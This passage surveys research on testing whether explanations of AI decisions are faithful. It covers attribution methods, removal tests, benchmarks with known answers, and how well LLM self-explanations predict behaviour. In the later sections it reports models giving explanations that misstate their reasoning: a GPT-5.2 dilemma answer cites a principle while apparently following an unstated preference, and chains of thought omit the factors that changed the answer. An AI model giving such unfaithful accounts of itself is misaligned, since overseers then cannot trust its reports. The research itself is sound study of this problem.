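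The copy is unnecessary if the model that people use can already handle missing inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa is normally trained for a particular task on complete texts, so the researchers hid random words during that stage too. Performance did not fall on any of the 16 datasets, and a statistical check confirmed that texts with hidden words were no longer out of distribution.

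Madsen and colleagues build masking into training from the start. They work at the company Guide Labs, and their language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring text with random parts hidden. They call an attribution faithful for a given set of interventions, such as hiding a word, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, to within a stated tolerance.
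- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions create.

Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the actual change in the output, Δ̂ is the change the scores predict, and ξ is the tolerance. Gradients, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes, often fail the agreement condition. Blacking out pixels usually fails the validity condition.

Whether both conditions hold depends on which interventions are chosen. For example, the refused applicant's one-at-a-time scores agree with single removals but not with the removal of all three features. Steerling-8B's scores for input words also measure the effect of hiding one word at a time, so they agree with single removals by definition. They may not predict the effect of hiding several words together, which a deletion curve measures.

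This approach helps only people who can choose how to train the model. Steerling-8B also has other interpretability features, including a layer that routes its predictions through named concepts, and the full set may reduce its capability. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which makes any loss hard to judge. In separate experiments at many scales, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept layer reduced capability slightly and that the loss did not grow with scale.

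### Explanations optimised for the test

Researchers can also train an explanation method to do well on a removal test, but a better score then does not necessarily mean a more faithful explanation. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained networks to produce masks that preserve or disrupt a classifier's answer. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool a classifier, so a mask can succeed without marking a sensible region. Networks trained only to disrupt a fixed classifier produced masks that were very poor at locating the objects in the images.

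A mask that matches the object poorly may still be faithful, because the classifier may rely on the background. Phang and colleagues got better matches when they kept retraining the classifier on masked images and trained the masks against several of its past versions. They point out that this changes what the masks explain, because they now mark regions that any classifier of that type might use, not necessarily the ones the original classifier uses.

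Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise insertion and deletion curves directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce heat maps for a fixed image classifier. Computing the whole curve for every training image would be too slow, so they sample a few points on it:

1. Pick a random number k and keep the k pixels that the heat map ranks highest.
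2. Replace the rest with black, a blurred version of the image or random noise.
3. Run the classifier, and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the classifier's original answer.

Sorting pixels into a ranking has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of the sorting step.

Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on four image classifiers, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM had the highest average score, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for plain saliency maps. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. They suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a heat map instead of searching for the best one for each image, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

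The heat maps did well on some other checks too. They changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so the second network had not simply learned to outline objects. Blacking out 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change one classifier's answer, compared with 24.2% for RISE.

The scores depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. On the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black pixels, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur. It beat RISE and integrated gradients with all three, but it had also used all three in training, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar replacement. The check that counts how many pixels must be blacked out before the classifier's answer changes is also based on removing pixels, so it can't independently confirm the result.

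Even if an optimiser finds the best ranking by area, that ranking identifies the best set of features of every size only if these sets are nested, meaning that the best pair includes the best single feature, and so on. Suppose a bankruptcy alone gives a refusal score of 0.6, while late payments and high debt give a score of 1 together but 0 separately. The best single feature is the bankruptcy, but the best pair is the other two, so no single ranking can identify both. Møller and colleagues accept that nesting is unrealistic for many models, but argue that their method remains reasonable without it.

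A top score is therefore good evidence that a ranking finds pixels whose removal changes the classifier's output under the chosen fill-ins. It is weaker evidence about how the classifier handles ordinary photographs, because the four classifiers were not trained on images with missing parts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* also searches for the explanations that score best, but it uses a model trained on text with hidden words, so a high score is less likely to be an artifact of damaged inputs.

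### Changing patterns inside the network

Removal tests can also target the patterns that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds inside a network. A researcher can switch a pattern off or strengthen it, let the rest of the network run, and measure the change in output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used these interventions to test SHAP scores for the patterns in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

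They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the SAE patterns whether a film review is positive or negative. They used SHAP to score each pattern's contribution to the probe's output and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. They then strengthened 116 patterns one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. To separate these effects from the SAE's own errors, they compared each result with a run in which the SAE rebuilt the activity with no pattern strengthened.

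For a linear probe, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the measured effects was 0.256. This was statistically significant but modest, as the SHAP ranking accounts for less than 7% of the variation in the ranking by effect. The correlation for direction, which measures whether patterns with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful", was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. A small neural network probe gave similar correlations of 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, and the direction correlation was again not significant.

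An engineer who used these averaged scores to choose which patterns to adjust would find influential ones somewhat more often than by chance. But they would not know whether strengthening a pattern would make GPT-2's output more positive or more negative, so they could easily increase the model's negativity while trying to reduce it.

Averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. With a linear probe, a pattern's SHAP score in a sentence is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activity in that sentence and its average activity in a reference sample. Suppose a pattern has a weight of 2, and its activity is 1 in half of all sentences and 0 in the rest. Its score is +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, so the scores average 0 even though the pattern always pushes the probe towards "positive". In real data, small differences between the reference sample and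 the sentences being scored push the average slightly above or below 0, so its sign is largely due to chance.

Two other results fit this account. The probe's raw weights, which keep their signs, correlated at 0.410 with the direction of the effects. SHAP scores for individual sentences also matched the direction better than the averaged scores did, but among active patterns in the linear probe, their correlation with the effects of switching patterns off was still only 0.144.

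SHAP may not be responsible for the rest of the mismatch either, because its scores explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. The SHAP calculation is exact for a linear probe, but the probe may rely on patterns that carry information about sentiment and have little effect on GPT-2's next word. The study therefore tests the combination of probe and SHAP, which is what a practitioner would use, rather than SHAP alone. It also covers only one small model, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on random samples of 20 patterns, none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

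Interventions on patterns can also go out of distribution, because strengthening a pattern too far may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Madsen and colleagues therefore limit such changes to the range of values that occur in practice. Xie and Al-Moubayed tried several strengths and chose the smallest one that had a measurable effect, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

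In a last experiment, they edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a pattern whose activity had changed above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, even though GPT-2's output had moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many patterns, each too slightly to detect. They therefore caution that patterns may still carry the information even if switching off a single one has no effect.

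## Testing explanations against known answers

Researchers can also build a case where they already know the correct explanation and check whether a method finds it. In the loan model, for example, the rule ignores the postcode flag, so a method meant to show which features the rule uses should give the flag a score of 0.

For the other two features, the right score depends on what the method measures. Late payments should score 0 if the method measures the effect of removing only that feature, and 1/2 if it computes Shapley values with a baseline input. The known answer therefore has to match what the method measures, and in several published tests it doesn't.

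### Models simple enough to read

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested five explanation methods on additive models, whose output is a sum of separate terms that each use one or more features. For example, if the model is x₁ + x₂x₃ and the features have values 2, 3 and 4, the first term contributes 2 and the second contributes 12 to the output of 14. LIME and SHAP also describe an output as a sum of contributions, so additive models should be easy for them to explain.

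The researchers used 2,000 randomly generated formulas and models trained on four real datasets. If a term used several features, they compared the term's value with the sum of the method's scores for those features. In the example above, scores of 2, 5 and 7 would pass, as would 2, 12 and 0, so the test doesn't check how a method divides credit within a term.

On the formulas, every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions between them, and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best. On the three real tabular datasets, its error was at most 0.003, on a scale where 0 means the scores are in the right proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the true contributions. LIME's error was 0.06 to 0.19 for additive neural networks and 0.71 to 0.95 for models that fit smooth curves.

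SHAP's success was close to guaranteed. Shapley values add up across terms, so once Carmichael and Scheirer adjust for averages, exact SHAP scores that treat features as independent would match every term. SHAP's remaining errors probably come from estimating the scores with samples.

The test also penalized LIME for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. LIME reports slopes, and the researchers multiplied each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. For the term x² at x = 3, the slope is 6, so even a perfect local fit gives a contribution of 18, when the true contribution is 9. LIME's scores are not a reliable measure of contributions, but the slopes themselves may have been right.

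In another comparison, researchers trained 35 transparent models on 14 public datasets. The models were decision trees, linear or logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as separate evidence. The researchers read off each model's most important features and checked whether LIME, SHAP and two other methods identified the same ones. LIME did worst on naive Bayes models, whose outputs follow curves that a linear surrogate can't match. It did better on datasets with more categorical features and fewer continuous ones. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were usually relevant, but both methods missed other relevant features, and none of the four reproduced the full ranking well.

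SHAP was very precise on decision trees but poor on regressions. The test treated the features with the largest weights in a regression as the most important, whereas SHAP multiplies each weight by how far the applicant's value for that feature is from the average. If income has the largest weight but an applicant's income is exactly average, SHAP correctly gives income a score of 0, and the test counts this as a mistake.

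### Data with built-in answers

Nobody can inspect a large neural network and see which parts of an input determined its output, so many researchers build datasets where they know which parts matter. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) placed simple shapes on backgrounds that ranged from regular stripes to 5,640 different textures. The label depended only on the shapes. They trained networks on these images and compared heat maps from 13 methods with the known importance of each shape. Methods that pass the output back through the network, such as gradients, produced more accurate but noisier heat maps than Grad-CAM and its relatives or methods that hide parts of the image, such as LIME and RISE.

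This design assumes that the network learned the intended rule. A network that is supposed to count shapes might instead use the total area they cover, and a faithful explanation would then score poorly. The same problem affects tabular data. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* proposes 11 artificial datasets that record, for each row, which of 48 features determined the label. The datasets deliberately range from ones on which a standard model predicts well to ones on which it predicts badly. When the model predicts badly, it has not learned the rule, so the recorded features are a poor guide to what it does.

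In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) take the known answer from the trained model. They build on *FunnyBirds* (2023), a collection of 50,500 artificial bird pictures with removable parts such as beaks and wings. They remove one part and treat the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are not out-of-distribution.

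Researchers turned bird images into silhouettes, then into time series that trace each outline, and added an artificial table with three features. They scored nine explanation methods by how much the importance they assigned overlapped with the true importance, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Data | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
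| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | SHAP, 0.007 |
| Table | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

The gradient was almost certain to do well in the table, because a feature's true importance was defined as the change in output when the feature fell by 0.01, and a gradient measures the effect of very small changes. Integrated gradients and SHAP compared each feature with a baseline of 0, so their scores could differ from the expected answer and still be correct. Taking the known answer from the model removes the doubt about what the model learned, but the answer is then the result of a removal test. For the refused loan applicant, that answer would be 0, 0 and 0, and the baseline Shapley values would count as wrong.

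A third option is to build the network by hand. *WOMBAT* (2026) does this with networks that detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no mistakes on more than 5 million molecules without the group. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two explanation methods designed for networks that process graphs, mostly did no better than chance, while gradient methods and a version of SHAP did far better. These results are unusually clear because any error must come from the explanation method, but the networks are much simpler than trained ones.

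### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, such as a hospital's mark on its X-rays. Engineers often use explanations to look for shortcuts, so planting one makes a realistic test. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then compared heat maps with the known outlines of the animals. Its user study suggested that people may not make reliable decisions with an explanation method even if it can reveal a shortcut.

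A heat map can only highlight what is in the image. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures, so it often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, could not reveal the cause of such a mistake, because the cause was a missing patch. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the related concern that explanations may not help users who don't know which shortcut to look for. The researchers tested this by planting a tag, a stripe or a blur in medical images.

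A heat map that highlights a shortcut may be weak evidence that the model learned it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. In the first group's training images, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second group's, it appeared on half of each, and in the third group's, on none. The networks in the first group clearly used the watermark. Their score (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

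Yet all five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever way the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in that area's importance, compared with only 2–3% for whether the watermark had been informative during training. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to conspicuous parts of an image. Supporting this, some methods gave the watermark less importance than usual when the researchers inverted the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values.

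These findings cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when researchers used a heat map to find that an image classifier relied on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. The heat map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

The heat maps in the new experiment may have been right about the networks, though. A watermark can disturb a network trained without any, and the score of those networks fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half of the test images had one. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the pixel scores, which might have shown whether the watermark pushed a network towards "dog". But an engineer still can't conclude from a highlighted watermark that the network learned a shortcut.

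### Features that help without being informative

The networks trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal may also have used the watermarks, because detecting one could help a network discount it and recognise the animal underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

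Suppose a bank wants to estimate an applicant's usual balance. It knows how much rent the applicant paid this week and today's balance, which is the usual balance minus that rent. The rent is unrelated to the usual balance, but a model that adds it to today's balance gets exactly the right answer. For an applicant who has £400 today and has just paid £600 in rent, the model outputs £1,000. With a baseline of zero for both features, the Shapley values are £400 for today's balance and £600 for the rent, so the larger score goes to the feature that provides no information about the usual balance by itself.

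The example adapts one from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, who also give a noisier case. Two features share noise with correlation c, and only the first is related to the target. The best linear model has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the noise in each feature. If the first feature is much noisier than the second, the uninformative feature gets the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that can give importance to suppressors, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores for a problem with two features. Removal tests don't catch the problem, because deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse and so seems to confirm its importance.

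Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They think people need this condition to diagnose a model, make scientific discoveries or decide where to intervene. For example, a large importance score for a protected characteristic could mean that the model favours one group, or that it uses the characteristic to correct another feature.

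Whether the £600 is a mistake depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model or about applicants. It is faithful to the model, because the output would drop to £400 if a clerk entered the rent as 0. But it is misleading about applicants, because someone who pays £100 more in rent also has £100 less in the account, so the output stays the same. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to draw conclusions about the world from attribution scores, but a weaker objection to fidelity tests, which concern the model.

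It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), many benchmarks would miss it because their designers avoid realistic correlations between objects and backgrounds.

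### Checking the fidelity metrics

Researchers can also use known answers to test the fidelity metrics, since a good metric should give a correct explanation a good score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 images of simple shapes. For each image, they treated the pixels the tree checked to reach its answer as the correct explanation. They then computed four metrics on 2,000 images from each set.

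| Metric | Value they expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

According to the paper's summary, the best metric was 30% away from the value for a perfect explanation. In the paper's table, it was on average 21% away on black backgrounds and 51% away on textured ones. The researchers attribute the worse results on textures to out-of-distribution inputs and conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use.

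However, a correct account of a tree's path can do badly on a removal test. If a tree checks for late payments first when it applies the loan rule, the refused applicant's path contains only the late payments. That account is accurate, but its comprehensiveness is 0 because the high debt would still lead to a refusal if the late payments were removed. Some of the shortfall in the table may have the same cause. The drop on textured backgrounds is better evidence of unreliability, although the researchers trained a different tree for each set.

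Another approach is to check only whether a metric can tell the better of two explanations. A metric's diagnosticity is the probability that it does:

D(F) = P( F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v ),

where F is the metric and u and v are the explanations. A metric that returned random numbers would score 0.5.

To measure diagnosticity for written explanations, researchers need explanations that are false but sensible, because random text would not be a realistic alternative. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, obtain them by editing the facts that a language model relies on:

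1. Make two versions of the model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer.
2. Ask both versions whether Rihanna is a singer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each version. "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.
4. Apply the metric to the first version and check that it scores the matching explanation higher.

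In the main experiments, they made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt. They tested seven metrics on four tasks, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the results for three metrics that apply to reasoning written before the answer. The paraphrasing metric rewords the reasoning and treats a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. The filler tokens metric replaces the reasoning with dots and treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words influence the explanation and the answer.

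| Metric (Qwen / Gemma) | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

None of the seven metrics scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, though never by much, and the difference was significant in five. CC-SHAP was the best of the three metrics that apply to explanations written after the answer. On the multi-step questions, no metric did significantly better than chance. These results support Sun's view that validating faithfulness tests is an open problem because the tests' conclusions vary across tasks and models.

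The scores for analogies are hard to interpret because the edits may not have worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that was supposed to be faithful. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies.

Metrics that give only a yes-or-no verdict scored close to 0, much lower than guessing would, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and these metrics often give both explanations the same verdict. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-tokens metric scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.82 when it measured the change in the model's confidence. A finer scale does help a metric separate two explanations, but counting ties as failures exaggerates the improvement.

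### From built cases to deployed models

An explanation method's rank on one test with a known answer does not reliably carry over even to another such test. In the 2026 tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the gradient method was nearly perfect on tabular data, but on silhouettes it scored at chance level on a second measure. Choosing a method for a large deployed model based on such a ranking would be unwise.

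An explanation method's failures on models with known answers generalize better to other models than its successes do. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that struggles with simple additive models should not be expected to do well on neural networks with many more interactions. Haufe and colleagues similarly regard benchmarks as only partial validation, but useful for finding counterexamples. This reasoning is sound if the known answer is the quantity the method is meant to estimate. LIME estimates slopes, so a mismatch with known contributions would not justify rejecting it.

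Researchers also have to give up some certainty about the answer to test more realistic models. They know exactly how a hand-built molecule detector works, but it has little in common with a commercial language model. The edited language models are much closer to deployed ones, but the edits sometimes fail, and then nobody knows which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava found no clear trend in diagnosticity across models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, so researchers can't simply extrapolate the results to larger models.

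*Scrutinizing XAI* recommends realistic simulations for each field of application. A bank, for example, could plant a rule in a copy of its own records, such as refusing everyone with the postcode flag, and train its usual kind of model on that copy. It would first change the flag to confirm that the model's decisions depended on it, then check whether the explanations named it. It would also need to train a second model on records where the flag had no effect on the decision, and check that the explanations of that model didn't name the flag.

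## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

When a language model explains its own answer in words, researchers can test whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, as a faithful explanation should. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. They can't remove the highest-scoring features and watch the output, because the explanation gives no feature scores. Testing simulatability resembles the forward simulation that people did in earlier experiments, except that the observer is usually another language model and the researchers grade the explanation.

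Suppose a language model applies the loan rule and refuses the applicant who has all three features. An observer then has to predict its decision on someone whose only problem is high debt. The explanation "late payments or high debt would each have been enough" leads the observer to predict a refusal, which is right. "Late payments combined with high debt" would probably lead the observer to predict an approval, which is wrong. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't distinguish these two explanations, because both name the same features.

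### Measuring the gain in prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this criterion into a measurement with four steps:

1. Give a model a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Choose a related question, such as one about a patient who differs only in age.
3. Ask a second model, the predictor, how the first model will answer the related question. The predictor sees the original question and answer, and makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
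4. Put the related question to the first model and check both predictions.

The difference in accuracy between the two predictions is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is usually right without the explanation has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

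If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations eliminated 30% of the predictor's errors. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no change in accuracy, and a negative value means the predictor did better without the explanations.

The result depends on the choice of related questions. Inserting random words, as some earlier tests did, can produce questions that make no sense. If a related question is too different from the original, it tests knowledge that isn't in the explanation. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. An observer can't use this to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

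Mayne and colleagues therefore paired real records that differed in at most two features. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and a seventh contained road dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups of people. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, and every question had two possible answers.

### Results for 18 models

The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all of which now include newer models. Five models served as predictors, and the table shows results for six of the 18, averaged across the predictors.

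| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Explanations that misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

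Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The gain varied more by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the road dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made predictions worse.

Some of the remaining errors would occur even with perfect explanations, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' actual gains were about 35%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

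The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points, a normalised gain of about a quarter, and the other three improved by 11 or 12 points, a normalised gain of about a third. Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias. When a model's answer stayed the same across a pair, predictors wrongly expected a change 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% of the time with one. An explanation could reduce this bias by making the original answer sound well founded, even if it did not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

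### Explanations that misled every predictor

Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One such explanation came from GPT-5.2, in a dilemma where a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the "principle of not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

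The men died in both versions, which would fit a gender preference missing from the explanation. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Most misleading explanations did not follow this pattern. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, and were not hiding social bias.

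### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it came from the model that gave the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They used only predictors from outside both families.

A model's own explanations did better than the outside replacements in all five families, but only slightly. Their average normalised gain was 30–36%, compared with 28–33% for the replacements, and the difference within a family ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The replacements therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

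Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to self-knowledge that outside observers lack. Some of it could come from private reasoning text that a model wrote before answering. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such text, still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage in a different experiment (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict itself and, separately, the other model, from the same amount of data. A model with private access to its own workings should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but neither did.

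Karvonen and colleagues note that another study found an advantage with the same two models in a narrower task, so the effect may be fragile or require more training data. The evidence that self-explanations help predict what a model will do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they draw on self-knowledge.

### Open-ended answers

A patient record contains a dozen or so features, so an explanation that names one of them has a fair chance of being relevant. But in an ordinary conversation, almost any detail of the prompt could have caused the answer. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to identify the cause.

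In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 runs it misstated the function's range, claiming for example that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9 when the true range is 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the names had misled the model. A good explanation of the mistake would let an observer predict that renaming the parameters reduces the errors.

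Self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five predictors in this setting. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models to reproduce explanations that the system had found. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The researchers suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the type of task was different. They had also deliberately selected surprising behaviour, which may be harder to explain than a typical answer. But surprising behaviour is often what people want explained, so the gains on short records are a poor guide to how useful a chatbot's account of its own mistake is.

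Tools that read a network's internal activity did not improve predictions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 at predicting behaviour from the conversation alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With any one of three such tools, including a sparse autoencoder, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. When the researchers checked one tool on edits that had changed the model's behaviour, its output included the causal link for only 0.6% of them.

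*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned feature scores into sentences and asked a language model to predict another model's answers from them. Plain template sentences about the most important evidence were substantially more useful than a fluent rewrite.

Prompting can also make explanations more convincing but less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models edited inputs to change their own answers, and the researchers checked whether the answers changed. Larger models succeeded more often. When a prompt steered the models towards a rationale, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people would choose, but changed the answer less often.

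### Predicting well for the wrong reason

An explanation can pass a prediction test and still describe the wrong process. In the bank's records, applicants have the postcode flag exactly when they have late payments. Suppose the explanation is that the model refuses anyone with the postcode flag or high debt. An observer who believed this would correctly predict the decision for every applicant in the records, even though the model never uses the flag. Taking related inputs from real data avoids unnatural questions, but the test then cannot distinguish between features that always occur together in that data.

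Testing every possible input would solve that problem. But no prediction test can tell apart the two loan programs described earlier, because they make the same decisions even though they run their checks in different orders.

One reply is that most people want to know how the model behaves, not how it computes. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and they explicitly exclude claims about internal computation. Mayne and colleagues argue that people value explanations mainly for showing how a model treats similar cases, and that LIME and SHAP are based on the same idea.

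This reply works if the test covers the changes the reader cares about. An applicant wondering whether to clear a debt needs only a correct prediction. But an applicant who moved house because of the postcode explanation would still have late payments and no longer have the flag. The records never contained that combination, and the model would refuse the loan again.

The reply is weaker when someone reads a model's reasoning to check whether the model is hiding something. The models in Mayne and colleagues' experiments had no clear reason to misreport, and the researchers leave open whether their results would hold for a model that had one.

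Testing the mechanism itself requires intervening inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find patterns that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing a chain of thought. Removing these shared patterns lowered the probability of the direct answer far more than removing the same number of other active patterns.

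However, overlap was a poor guide to the size of this effect. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average effect. In a case study, some of the patterns that mattered most never appeared in the written reasoning. An observer could therefore predict the answer well from a chain of thought that omits part of what produced that answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

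Other tests look for such omissions directly. Suppose a model approves a loan, but refuses it when the loan officer adds "I think we should refuse this one" to the request. If the model's explanation mentions only the applicant's debt, it omits the remark that changed the decision.

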